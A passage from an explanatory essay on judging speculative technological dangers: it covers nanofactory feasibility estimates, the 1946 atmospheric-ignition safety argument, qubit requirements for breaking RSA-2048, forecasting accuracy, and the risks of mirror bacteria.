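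Chris Phoenix and Philip Moriarty argued about those black boxes in the comments below Jones's article. Phoenix, who co-founded an organisation to study molecular manufacturing, wrote that for many applications the choice of chemistry does not matter much, and that the ability to do engineering design matters more. Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham, replied that any such factory would depend on the detailed chemistry of each assembly step, and that nobody had yet demonstrated a single step of the kind *Nanosystems* describes. Phoenix's position would be reasonable if there were many workable chemistries. But Moriarty expected every proposed system to run into similar trouble at its surfaces, and in that case the higher-level design would be worth very little.

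The route to a nanofactory is just as uncertain. Drexler would begin with soft machines that work in water, as the machinery of cells does, and use them to make harder ones until the factory could operate without water. In a soft system, water carries molecules to where they are needed and keeps turning them until they fit, so machinery would have to take over both jobs. Drexler suggests introducing this machinery while the system is still wet and then reducing the water as convenient, though according to the notes of the 2015 conversation, he has not written extensively about this step. Jones told Open Philanthropy that it was completely unclear how anyone would make the transition, but that he could not rule it out on specific technical grounds.

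A finished nanofactory might work even if no series of working machines could lead to one. Failure of the soft route would not settle whether one could be built, because Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle favour building diamond structures directly, without a soft stage.

More recent progress bears mainly on core APM. In a broad review, Shvydun and colleagues describe boxes, gears and rotors that researchers have folded out of DNA. They see scaling up as a huge barrier, because each step from small to large adds places where assembly can fail. A kilogram of diamond contains about 50 million billion billion atoms, so a factory that misplaced only one atom in a trillion would still make 50 trillion mistakes. A spanner could tolerate that many, but the parts of another nanofactory might not.

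### How the definition drives the estimate

Snodin turned all this into rough probabilities, while warning that they were unstable guesses based on relatively shallow thinking.

| Target | What it requires | Chance that it is feasible in principle |
|---|---|---|
| Core APM | Precise machines that join small molecules | Certain, since ribosomes do this |
| Complex APM | Many stiff parts, high speed, a vacuum and a range of product sizes | About 50% |
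| Consequential APM | All of that, plus low cost, high output and a wide range of products | 5–25% |
| Advanced nanotechnology | Roughly the capabilities of consequential APM, by any nanoscale machinery | 20–70% |

Snodin gives complex APM a 50% chance of being feasible because nobody has shown that it is impossible, but there might, for example, be no suitable arrangement of atoms for its parts. If complex APM is feasible, Snodin sees a 10–50% chance that consequential APM is too, since the machines might be unreliable or very expensive to maintain. Multiplying the two estimates gives a 5–25% chance that both are feasible.

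The last row drops the requirement for stiff parts and mechanical positioning. Consequential APM is one kind of advanced nanotechnology, so the broader class can't be less likely, and Snodin estimates that it is about three times as likely. Two people with the same evidence could honestly put the chance of "nanotechnology" at 5% and 70% if they meant different targets and didn't say so.

Someone worried about cheap, mass-produced weapons should use the broad definition, because a weapon made by soft, wet machinery is just as dangerous as one made by hard machinery. The broad definition is harder to test, since an engineer can calculate how far a diamond arm would wobble but not how every possible nanoscale machine would behave. It is probably best to define the target by what it could do and to treat each proposed design as one way of getting there. If Jones's doubts about Drexler's hard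 machinery proved correct, the estimated probability of advanced nanotechnology should fall, but not to zero.

### Calculating that a catastrophe is impossible

Drexler needed only one working design to show that a technology was possible. Proving that a technology cannot cause a particular catastrophe is usually harder, because it requires showing that every route to the catastrophe fails.

In 1942, some of the physicists planning the first atomic bomb discussed whether it might set fire to the atmosphere. Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing heat that would fuse more nitrogen, and so on. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that Hans Bethe, who would soon lead the theorists at Los Alamos, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. Bethe thought a runaway fire extremely unlikely.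 But *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains that the physicists could not call it impossible, because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The first bomb test went ahead in July 1945.

Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, set out the argument in a secret Los Alamos report the following year. A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air produces energy faster than it loses it. Fusion produces the energy. The hot nuclei pass some of it to electrons, which give off X-rays, and these escape because air is transparent to them. The three physicists compared the two rates:

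safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" (1946) calculated a safety factor for a fusion fire in the air, which is the ratio of the energy the fire loses to the energy it gains. The fire dies out if this ratio is above 1. Without measurements, the report deliberately overstated the danger wherever there was uncertainty. Its most pessimistic version assumed that nitrogen nuclei fused as often as their size allowed, even at energies where their electrical repulsion would normally keep them apart. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature considered. The safety factor fell to a minimum of 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees, while nuclear explosions heat the air to a few million. The report also calculated that in a fireball large enough to be a concern, electrons would lose further energy by colliding with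 light, which would put the fire out.

This is exploratory engineering used to argue that something can't happen. Drexler argued that his machine would work even under unfavourable assumptions. The Los Alamos physicists likewise made the case harder for themselves, by arguing that the fire would go out even under assumptions that favoured it.

Their argument depended on having listed every way the air could burn. They considered hydrogen from steam and further reactions involving the products of the first ones, but conceded a distant possibility that the fire could sustain itself in some less simple way. They recommended more work because the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations. Wiescher and Langanke note that the list left out the neutrons released by the bomb, which turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon. This reaction could not ignite the air, but by the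 1960s nuclear tests had doubled the proportion of radioactive carbon in the atmosphere.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran the experiments in the 1950s, after acquiring an accelerator for the purpose. Alexander Zucker, one of the physicists, recalled that for security reasons nobody told them directly why the data were wanted. The experiments showed that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than the 1946 report had assumed, so the safety margin was wider than the report had calculated.

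### When the argument itself may be wrong

Suppose that experts calculate the chance of a catastrophe as one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of a catastrophe if the experts' argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound, and read the vertical bar as "given". Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

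In their example, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The first term of the formula comes to just under 1 in a billion and the second to 1 in a million. The overall risk is therefore about a thousand times what the experts calculated, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that they made a mistake.

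An extremely small calculated risk is hardly more reassuring than a very small one, because the calculation itself may be wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. Even if the chance of an error in the physics were only one in a billion, and the chance of disaster given such an error were also one in a billion, the resulting risk of 10⁻¹⁸ would be 10²² times that figure.

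Ord and colleagues say an argument can fail in three ways: the underlying theory may be inadequate, the model may leave out something important, or the calculations may be wrong. If a theory is 99.9% likely to be adequate, and the model and the calculations are each 99% likely to be right, the argument has about a 2% chance of being flawed. Real error rates are hard to measure, but from retractions of biomedical papers they infer that at least one paper in 1,000 probably contains a serious flaw. Even a trivial slip can cause a large error. A misprinted unit in *Nanosystems* originally made a figure for the strength of materials a billion times too high.

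The probability of catastrophe if the argument fails, P(X|not A), is harder to estimate. The 1 in 1,000 in the example is made up, and a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. The safety case for an earlier American accelerator relied partly on the survival of the Earth and Moon despite similar collisions caused by cosmic rays. Five years after the machine started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that this evidence was weaker than it seemed, because nobody would be around to observe the planets that had not survived. They corrected the argument, and the estimated risk was still below one in a trillion per year. A reasonable value for P(X|not A) is the probability a well-informed person would have given before seeing the argument, since a failed argument gives little reason to change that estimate.

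Ord and colleagues calculated how low this probability would have to be for the Geneva accelerator. They assumed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, P(X|not A) would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume such a low figure without a substantive argument, but they had no evidence for a higher one either. The formula is therefore more useful here for identifying what needs checking than for estimating the risk.

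The formula also applies to claims that a technology is impossible. Smalley's argument, if sound, rules out nanofactories. Someone who is 90% confident that it is sound, and who would give nanofactories even odds of being feasible if it is unsound, should put their overall chance of being feasible at 5%, which is half of the remaining 10%.

The United States' Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954, showed that P(not A) can be high even when capable scientists know the stakes. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, the laboratory's scientists had predicted that the bomb would yield 6 to 7 megatons, but it produced 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles, irradiating islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

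Ord and colleagues use Bravo as their example of a faulty model. Their explanation, which was the usual one, is that the designers overlooked the contribution of lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel. *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) shows that this explanation is false. Modern computer codes at Los Alamos indicate that lithium-7 added little to the yield, and a physicist at the Livermore laboratory got similar results with its own codes. Bates and Chadwick speculate that the designers may have misjudged how the bomb's materials behaved under extreme conditions, but think the real reason may never be fully understood.

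This correction makes Bravo a better example of the general point, but it is no longer as good an example of a faulty model. Seventy years later, specialists at the laboratory that designed the bomb cannot say whether the theory, the model or the calculations were wrong. The accepted explanation of the mistake was also wrong, and it survived for decades in popular histories and in the laboratory's own documents.

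The argument about igniting the atmosphere was less vulnerable to error than the prediction of Bravo's yield. Bravo's designers wanted a best estimate, which can easily be wrong in either direction. The 1946 report gave a limit based on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, so many possible errors would have left its conclusion intact. An error as large as Bravo's, a factor of a little over two, would have exceeded the safety factor of 1.6, but that figure applied only at temperatures far beyond those of any bomb.

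The best protection against a hidden flaw is a second argument that does not share the assumptions of the first. If two truly independent arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. The Oak Ridge measurements nearly provided such a second argument for the atmosphere, because they tested the assumption for which the 1946 report had the least evidence. But they came several years after the first bomb test.

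## Measuring the distance from today's technology

A technology that the laws of physics allow may be anywhere from five to five hundred years away. Assessors usually measure the distance with a *gap analysis*. They list what the finished technology requires and measure how much of each requirement people can already meet. They then look for the bottleneck, the requirement that will take longest to meet, and estimate how quickly that gap is closing.

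Suppose a family needs a permit and a 60-cubic-metre hole to build a pool. They dig 6 cubic metres in the first weekend, so at that rate the hole will take nine more. The permit takes six months, so it is the bottleneck, and digging faster would not get the pool built any sooner. If the council granted the permit tomorrow, the family could shorten the wait by halving the pool's size, which would leave four weekends of digging. The distance to a target can shrink because people can do more or because the target turns out to require less.

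### Technology readiness levels

NASA began developing *technology readiness levels* in the 1970s to judge whether new equipment was mature enough for a space mission. The scale now has nine levels. At level 1, scientists have observed the basic principles. At level 3, an experiment has shown that the critical function works, at level 6 a prototype has worked in realistic conditions, and at level 9 the finished system has worked on a real mission. Managers often rate a whole system by its least mature essential part, which helps them find the bottleneck.

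This works well for a system under development, because its engineers have a design and can rate each part. Nobody can do that for a nanofactory, because its vital components are still what Richard Jones called black boxes. The levels are also only ranks, so they don't measure how far one stage is from the next. Moving from level 3 to level 4 might take a year, or it might never happen.

Readiness levels also work poorly for speculative technologies because they only measure progress in what people can build. Between 2019 and 2025, the estimated size of a quantum computer able to break RSA-2048 fell by a factor of 20. That brought the target much closer without any hardware having to move up a level.

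### What the code-breaking computer needs

Shor's algorithm specifies exactly what the code-breaking computer has to do, so its requirements are unusually easy to list. A run takes billions of resource-intensive logic steps called Toffoli gates. Good physical qubits make an error about once in a thousand operations, so engineers spread each unit of information over many of them, forming a *logical qubit*, and repeatedly check it for errors. In the *surface code*, the best-understood way of doing this, the physical qubits sit on a flat grid and interact only with their neighbours.

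*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that a quantum computer would need 20 million physical qubits to do this. The estimate assumes one error per thousand operations, a round of error checks every microsecond, and a control system that reacts within 10 microseconds.

Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million*, kept all these assumptions and changed the method. The older circuit did arithmetic on numbers as long as the one it was factoring. The new one works mainly with remainders after division by thousands of small primes and keeps only the leading digits of the result, an approach that three other researchers had published in 2024. This cut the number of logical qubits from a little over 6,000 to about 1,400. Most of these sit idle at any moment, so Gidney stored the idle ones in a denser code that takes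 430 physical qubits for each logical one, where an active one takes 1,352. The rest of the machine carries out the Toffoli gates:

1,280 idle × 430 + 131 active × 1,352 + 170,352 for computation = 897,864 physical qubits

Gidney rounded this up to a million to leave some slack. Each run takes about 12 hours, and the algorithm needs about nine successful runs, so the whole job takes roughly five days.

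The 2019 machine would have finished in 8 hours, so part of the reduction in qubits came from accepting a longer wait. Measured in qubit-days, the requirement fell only from about 6.7 million to 4.5 million. The better measure depends on the bottleneck, which is currently the qubit count, because building qubits is much harder than waiting five days.

### The estimates of 2026

Gidney saw no way to cut the qubit count by another factor of ten without changing the assumptions about hardware, which several groups did in 2026. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) uses codes that pack many logical qubits into one block, which requires connections between physical qubits that are not neighbours. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine whose qubits are single atoms. Lasers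 can bring any two atoms together, but each round of error checks takes a thousand times longer than in Gidney's design.

The Alice & Bob estimate mentioned earlier comes from *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026). Physical qubits are prone to two kinds of error, bit flips and phase flips. A cat qubit suppresses bit flips by design, so the machine uses most of its error correction on phase flips and needs far fewer physical qubits.

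| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Main demand on the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid, links to neighbours only |
| Gidney | Under 1 million | Under a week | The same |
| Webster and colleagues | Under 100,000 | About a month | Links beyond neighbours |
| Cain and colleagues, faster version | About 102,000 | 97 days | Movable atoms |
| Cain and colleagues, smaller version | 11,000–14,000 | Probably years | Movable atoms |
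| Pappalardo and colleagues | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Almost no bit flips |

The figure of 10,000 qubits in the title of the paper on atoms applies to elliptic-curve encryption, a different system with shorter keys, not to RSA-2048.

The design that needs the fewest qubits isn't necessarily the closest to being built. A team mostly from Google makes this point in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026). The Pinnacle design needs each qubit to connect to ten others, and nobody has yet simulated its codes extensively or found an efficient way to decode their error signals. Babbush and colleagues think that, for breaking elliptic-curve encryption, a flat grid of half a million qubits is probably easier to build than a Pinnacle machine with under 100,000. Google builds flat grids, so it has an interest in this conclusion,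 just as Alice & Bob has an interest in cat qubits. But the argument is sound, because a design that uses fewer parts may need them to be much better.

An assessor can test for this by relaxing the assumptions. The estimate of 22,593 cat qubits depends on the century without bit flips mentioned earlier. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that if bit flips were about an hour apart, which is close to the best average so far, the machine would need another layer of protection and about 45,000 qubits. Doubling the rate of phase flips would raise the original estimate only to 25,673. The estimate is therefore fairly robust to worse hardware, at least in theory, and 45,000 is the fairer number to compare with today's technology.

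### What exists, and where the bottleneck is

Existing hardware should be compared with a design that uses the same kind of qubit. Google's Willow chip has 105 qubits of the kind Gidney assumed, so Gidney's machine would need nearly 10,000 times as many. Cain and colleagues report that atomic machines have computed with up to about 500 qubits, a 200th of what the faster version of their design needs. The 6,100 atoms at the California Institute of Technology are closer to that number, but nobody has computed with them.

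Besides being larger, a quantum computer would need a much lower error rate. *A new record in quantum error correction* (Hughes, 2026) reports a test of Helios, a 98-qubit machine made by Quantinuum. Helios stored protected information with about five uncorrectable errors per million rounds, compared with 772 for Willow. Gidney's design allows one error per million billion rounds for each logical qubit. To meet that limit, Helios's error rate would have to fall by a factor of about 5 billion, though the comparison is rough because machines differ in what counts as a round.

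That gap is far larger than the 10,000-fold shortfall in qubits, but it may be easier to close. Each time engineers enlarge an error-correcting code by one step, the error rate falls by a roughly constant factor. Lupa.cz's *Anthropic navrhuje kvantové obvody, rekordní opravy kvantových chyb, korekce v reálném čase* gives this factor as about 12 for Helios. Nine more steps would cut the error rate by a factor of about 5 billion, which would be enough, if the pattern held that far. Each step takes more physical qubits, so the error problem becomes largely a problem of size. Assessors should compare how much work it would take to close each gap, because the largest ratio is not always the bottleneck.

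The most likely bottleneck is combining the required abilities in one machine. In separate experiments, researchers have trapped thousands of atoms, computed with hundreds, replaced lost atoms during operation, and made arrays of 360,000 laser traps that do not yet hold atoms. Cain and colleagues think these abilities are compatible but expect that combining them will take substantial engineering. Speed is also a problem, because the 97-day estimate assumes a round of error checks every millisecond, and rounds in recent experiments took several milliseconds. At four milliseconds a round, the computation would take more than a year.

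Some published measures of progress are too loosely defined to use in a gap analysis. OKdiario's *IBM, Oak Ridge y AMD estrenan una plataforma con 120 qubits* reports that IBM has run experiments with up to 70 logical qubits and 438 "hard operations", and that a US government competition has a target of 100 logical qubits and 100,000 hard operations by the end of 2028. Neither IBM nor its partner defines a hard operation precisely, so dividing the billions of Toffoli gates in Shor's algorithm by 438 would not give a meaningful measure of the gap.

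### How fast the gap is closing

If the requirement falls and the capability grows at steady percentage rates, the time left is

years = log₂(required ÷ available) ÷ (halvings of the requirement per year + doublings of the capability per year)

Here log₂ counts how many doublings it takes to get from what is available to what is required. A gap of 10,000 times is about 13.3 doublings. If hardware doubles every two years and the requirement never changes (both rates here are invented), the gap closes in about 27 years. If the requirement also halves every three years, the gap closes in about 16 years, 11 years sooner than a forecast based only on hardware would predict.

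The requirement has fallen faster than that. The drop from 20 million qubits to 1 million is 4.3 halvings in six years, or one every 17 months. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) fits a similar exponential decline to a series of estimates. Such curves are useful over a few years, but the decline can't continue for long, because a machine needs at least as many physical qubits as logical ones. The smallest circuit in the newest estimates uses about 1,300 logical qubits. At one halving every 17 months, the requirement would fall below that number in about 2038, which is impossible unless somebody finds a way to use fewer logical qubits.

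Curves like this should also use one set of hardware assumptions. A line from Gidney's million qubits to Alice & Bob's 22,593 would show a 40-fold improvement in 17 months, but much of that improvement comes from assuming a different and less proven kind of qubit.

The requirement may also become harder to observe. Babbush and colleagues estimated that a machine with under half a million physical qubits could break elliptic-curve encryption, nearly 20 times fewer than previously estimated. They withheld the circuits so that attackers could not use them, but published a cryptographic proof that the circuits exist. If other groups find further reductions and publish neither circuits nor proofs, the best public estimate will be too high, and assessors will think the target is further away than it is.

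### From distance to probability

A distance in qubits doesn't tell anyone how likely a danger is by a given date. In *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, Snodin made this conversion for advanced nanotechnology, the broad class of machinery that includes nanofactories. One way for it to arrive by 2040 would be for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, to come first and speed up the research:

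P = P(transformative AI by 2040) × P(nanotechnology is feasible) × P(someone develops it in time, given both)

P = 0.16 × 0.5 × 0.4 ≈ 3%

Snodin estimated a 4–5% chance that advanced nanotechnology arrives by 2040, including a 1–2% chance that it arrives without transformative AI coming first, and called the numbers "very made up".

Writing the estimate this way lets other people replace the parts they disagree with. The 16% dates from 2022 or earlier, and many people who work on AI now expect transformative AI much sooner. Replacing it with 80% raises the product to 16%. The 40% should then go up too, because earlier AI leaves more time before 2040. The 1–2% should go down, because it covers futures in which transformative AI does not come first, and these are now less likely.

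Some technologies have no median arrival date, the date by which they have an even chance of existing, because they may not be feasible. If the chance that nanofactories are feasible is 40%, the chance that anyone has built one can never exceed 40%. Snodin puts the chance that advanced nanotechnology is feasible at 20–70%, and gives 2110 as a median only on the assumption that it is feasible. The overall chance of its arriving by 2110 is therefore half the chance that it is feasible, or 10–35%. Quoting 2110 without the assumption makes the technology sound much more certain than Snodin thinks it is.

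### Chains of steps and alternative routes

Multiplying probabilities can also make a technology look less likely than it is. Suppose a technology needs five steps, each with a 0.7 chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 17%

If a technology requires five steps and each has a 0.7 chance of success, its overall chance is about 17%. An assessor who splits every step in two and carelessly gives each half a 0.7 chance, instead of about 0.84, gets 3%, although nothing about the technology has changed. Listing enough steps in this way can make almost any future look impossible.

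In August 2015 the American statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall, and Trump won. That alone doesn't prove the estimate wrong, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. But the stages were not independent. A candidate who has survived four of them has shown strengths that will probably help with the fifth, so the later probabilities should have been higher.

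Another common mistake is to consider only one route. If three independent routes lead to the same technology, and each has a 16.8% chance of working (the 17% above, before rounding), the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.168)³ ≈ 42%

Companies are pursuing at least three routes to a code-breaking computer, based on superconducting circuits, atoms and ions. There are fewer routes to a nanofactory, mainly Drexler's soft route and the direct assembly of diamond that Freitas and Merkle favour.

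Routes and steps are rarely independent, and the effect depends on which are linked. Suppose every step towards a nanofactory depends partly on whether surfaces at the nanoscale are as troublesome as Jones and Moriarty expect. Each step has a 0.9 chance of success if the surfaces are manageable and a 0.5 chance if they are not. If both cases are equally likely, each step has a 0.7 chance overall. The chance that all five succeed would be 17% if the steps were independent, but here it is 31%, because the steps tend to succeed or fail together.

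Links between routes, by contrast, lower the chance that at least one works. Three independent routes with a 31% chance each would give a 67% chance that at least one works. If all three depend on the same surfaces, the chance is only 51%, because bad surfaces would probably make them all fail. An assessor who finds a common cause should estimate the chances with and without it and average the two, as in this example.

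### The record of long-range forecasts

All these calculations depend on people's estimates, so the accuracy of past estimates matters. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright had a panel check the list. About half of the innovations had arrived in time, with a rate of about 80% in computing and communications and below 50% in the other fields.

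Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti found something similar in a 2018 study of forecasts made in the 1990s about military technology in 2020. They rated the overall accuracy as quite high, and forecasts about gathering and processing information were much more accurate than those about weapons and other physical effects.

A hit rate of one half is poor for events that forecasters called very likely, but it is much better than guessing, since most imaginable inventions don't arrive on time. The two studies cover only a few groups of forecasters, and neither shows how often an important technology arrived that nobody had listed. They also concern technologies expected within about 30 years, and there is little reason to think that forecasts about nanofactories in 2110 would do as well. The most useful finding is the contrast between computing and everything else. Nanofactories and mirror bacteria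 are physical, so forecasts about them deserve less trust than the better results in these studies suggest.

In the Delphi forecasting method, which the RAND Corporation developed after the Second World War, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. This stops one forceful person from dominating. But as the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) notes, some researchers think the pressure towards consensus suppresses valuable information. That would be a serious flaw in judging a remote danger, because the one expert who expects it soon may know something the others don't. It would be better to publish the full range of answers, with the reasons for the extreme ones.

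The National Research Council argues that a forecast should be judged by whether people make better decisions with it than they would have made without it, rather than by its accuracy. This is reasonable for preventable dangers, since a warning that leads to prevention will look inaccurate afterwards. However, it is even harder to check than accuracy, because nobody can observe the decisions people would have made without the forecast. The council also recommends using more than one method. Analysts can compare a gap analysis with a trend or an expert survey, and a large difference is a reason to look for an error.

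### Extrapolating from slow progress

When a field has moved slowly for decades, the simplest forecast is that it will continue at the same pace. Snodin guessed that scientists had come about 10% of the way to atomically precise manufacturing in 35 years. For example, the technique of moving single atoms with a microscope tip had improved little since IBM demonstrated it in 1989. At that rate, the remaining 90% would take another 315 years.

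This calculation assumes that the field advances by the same amount each year. Suppose instead that progress had grown tenfold over those 35 years, from 1% to 10% of the way. At the same rate of growth, the field would finish in another 35 years, in about 2057 instead of about 2337. The record of slow progress is consistent with both assumptions, so we can learn very little from it until someone specifies what the percentage measures. Snodin's conditional median of 2110 falls between the two dates.

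Slow progress is also weak evidence if few people have tried. Snodin guessed that $10–100 million a year went to research reasonably well aimed at advanced nanotechnology, most of it on microscope methods that did not seem the most promising. The first steps have few commercial uses, so companies have little reason to pay for them. We can't tell from the past 35 years whether a large, well-aimed programme would go much faster or confirm that the obstacles are as bad as they look.

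The National Research Council warns that extrapolation becomes less reliable when the forces behind a trend change. AI may be such a change. Some of the best evidence from 2026 comes from new estimates for the code-breaking computer, because researchers can compare them with earlier estimates on the same scale.

In November 2026, a team in Beijing used language models to search for a better version of Gidney's circuit (Li, Wang and colleagues, *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*). A separate program built the complete circuits, and the team checked them by simulation. They calculated mathematical limits for errors too rare for a simulation to catch, about one in 10 billion. Multiplying logical qubits by Toffoli gates gives a rough measure of the resources a circuit needs, and the best result was 70% below Gidney's lowest. That circuit also brought the number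 of Toffoli gates below a billion for the first time.

By the same measure, the resources required roughly halved in the six years between the 2019 circuit and Gidney's in 2025, then fell by a factor of 3.3 in the 18 months between Gidney's and the new one. In halvings per year, the second decline was more than six times as fast.

AI deserves only part of the credit. Gidney was mainly trying to save qubits, which left room to reduce the combined resource use. The largest reduction in gates came from sharing each table lookup among up to 24 primes, and Sharma and Lau had explored sharing among up to eight at about the same time. Sharma and Lau's best circuit already used about 42% fewer resources than Gidney's. The new circuit would run faster, but it might not need a smaller machine, because it uses 2,433 logical qubits, about a thousand more than the circuit on which Gidney based the million-qubit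 estimate.

A project by Harvard University and the companies Anthropic and QuEra found gains in a wider range of problems. According to Lupa.cz, language models redesigned quantum circuits for eight tasks and cut the combined requirement for qubits and running time by factors of 4 to more than 9,100. In one task, the number of qubits fell from about 190,000 to under 2,400. The largest gains probably came where people had made the least effort before, so they are weak evidence of how much AI could still reduce the requirements of Shor's algorithm, which experts have been improving for 30 years. But most speculative technologies have had far less expert attention than Shor's algorithm, so their requirements may fall further.

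AI can also open a route that the gap analysis missed, as the AI companies' discoveries about encryption in current use suggest. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that Anthropic had also found a method that quantum computers could use against some of the newer encryption designed to resist them, although the threat remains largely hypothetical.

These results all concern designs and mathematics, which a computer can check in hours or days. Building a million qubits that work together still takes factories, materials and repeated tests, and so far there is much less evidence that AI has sped up this work. Nanotechnology probably has the same split between design and construction. Snodin expected AI to help most with modelling molecules, as it already has with predicting the shapes of proteins, but a chemist still has to make each molecule and test whether it behaves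 as predicted. An assessor in 2026 should therefore estimate two rates of progress, a fast one for requirements a computer can check and a slower one for those somebody has to build and test.

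## Identifying intermediate milestones: the case of mirror life

A gap analysis estimates how far a technology is from a target, but it doesn't identify the points along the way at which people should stop and reassess. Biologists have argued about those points since December 2024, when 38 researchers warned in *Science* against making mirror bacteria. Most people in the debate agree that mirror molecules are useful and fairly safe, and that a hardy mirror bacterium in the environment might not be safe, but they disagree about the stages in between.

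### What makes a milestone informative

A milestone is informative if people can observe it, it removes a bottleneck, and it separates useful work from work that mainly serves the target technology.

It is hard to tell whether a milestone has been reached unless its definition leaves little room for argument. A National Academies report on human gene editing treated edits for serious diseases as acceptable and edits for other conditions as unacceptable. Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025), in *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, consider this a weak line because everyone agrees that sickle cell disease is serious, but people disagree about deafness or extreme shortness, so research can slide past the line one case at a time. They prefer the line between edits that affect only the patient and edits that the patient's descendants would inherit, because anyone can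 understand the difference.

A bad definition can also cover the wrong work. Alta Charo, a law professor who spoke at the National Academies workshop on mirror biology in September 2025, recalled that early bans on human cloning often covered pure laboratory research as well as attempts to produce a baby. In the 1970s, some bans on fetal tissue research also covered embryo research because they defined a fetus as anything that came from a fertilised egg.

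Even a well-defined milestone is of little use if nobody outside the laboratory hears about it. If researchers built a mirror version of a large cell component, everyone else would have to wait for them to publish before learning of it.

Simple arithmetic shows why the bottleneck matters. Suppose a target needs two more independent advances, one with a 90% chance of success and the other with a 10% chance. The chance that both succeed is 9%. It rises to only 10% if researchers achieve the easy one first, but to 90% if they achieve the hard one first. Journalists might call either advance a breakthrough, but only the hard one should change anyone's plans. Even a hard step is not a bottleneck if another route avoids it.

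Limits on research need to separate useful work from dangerous work, because a limit in the wrong place does harm. Evans and colleagues note that all biochemistry produces knowledge that could help make mirror life, so a rule against every precursor would close down the field. Banning only the last step would let research continue until making a mirror bacterium was almost trivial. The best place for a limit is after most of the benefits and before most of the danger, if such a point exists.

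Lean, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, compare mirror life with the modified RNA in vaccines and other medicines, which chemists keep making a little harder for the body to detect and break down. This resistance increases gradually, so no single experiment marks the point at which it becomes a concern. Lean and colleagues suggest a review whenever a measured property, such as how long a molecule lasts in tissue, passes a set threshold. They treat independent replication as different in kind, because a system either can do it or can't.

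The line between independent mirror cells and those that need outside help may be less sharp than its proponents think. SpudCell, the synthetic cell from Minnesota, divides only with its makers' help. If somebody made a mirror cell like this, regulators would have to decide how much help it could receive and still count as independent.

### The warning of December 2024

The 38 researchers based their warning on a technical report of about 300 pages. The Science article, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), starts from the fact that biological molecules recognise one another by shape. Many of the body's defences would not fit a mirror bacterium, just as a left-handed glove does not fit a right hand.

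The first of these defences are receptors that trigger an immune response when they bind to molecules found on bacteria, but they would probably not bind to the mirror versions. Later defences depend on enzymes that cut a bacterium's proteins into pieces, which immune cells then display so that the body starts making antibodies. Experiments have shown that mirror proteins resist this cutting and don't reliably lead to antibodies. Ordinary bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. Adamala and colleagues fear that mirror bacteria would get in just as easily and then keep multiplying.

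Rare inherited disorders give some idea of the consequences. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, describe one that disables many of the alarm receptors and another that prevents immune cells from displaying the pieces of protein. Both cause severe infections from early life, and at least 40% of patients die despite aggressive treatment. A mirror bacterium would probably evade more of the immune system than either disorder disables, though Cooper and Sweere call the analogy imperfect. They are also not independent of the warning, because Cooper was one of the 38 and Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which some of the 38 set up to continue the discussion.

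The argument about predators is similar. Phages, the viruses that kill more bacteria than anything else does, can reproduce only if the bacterium reads their genes, which a mirror bacterium could not do. Single-celled grazers might swallow mirror bacteria but probably could not digest them. Mirror molecules also last well outdoors. In one experiment that Cooper and Sweere cite, researchers could still detect a piece of mirror DNA in pond water after a year, while the ordinary version lasted a day.

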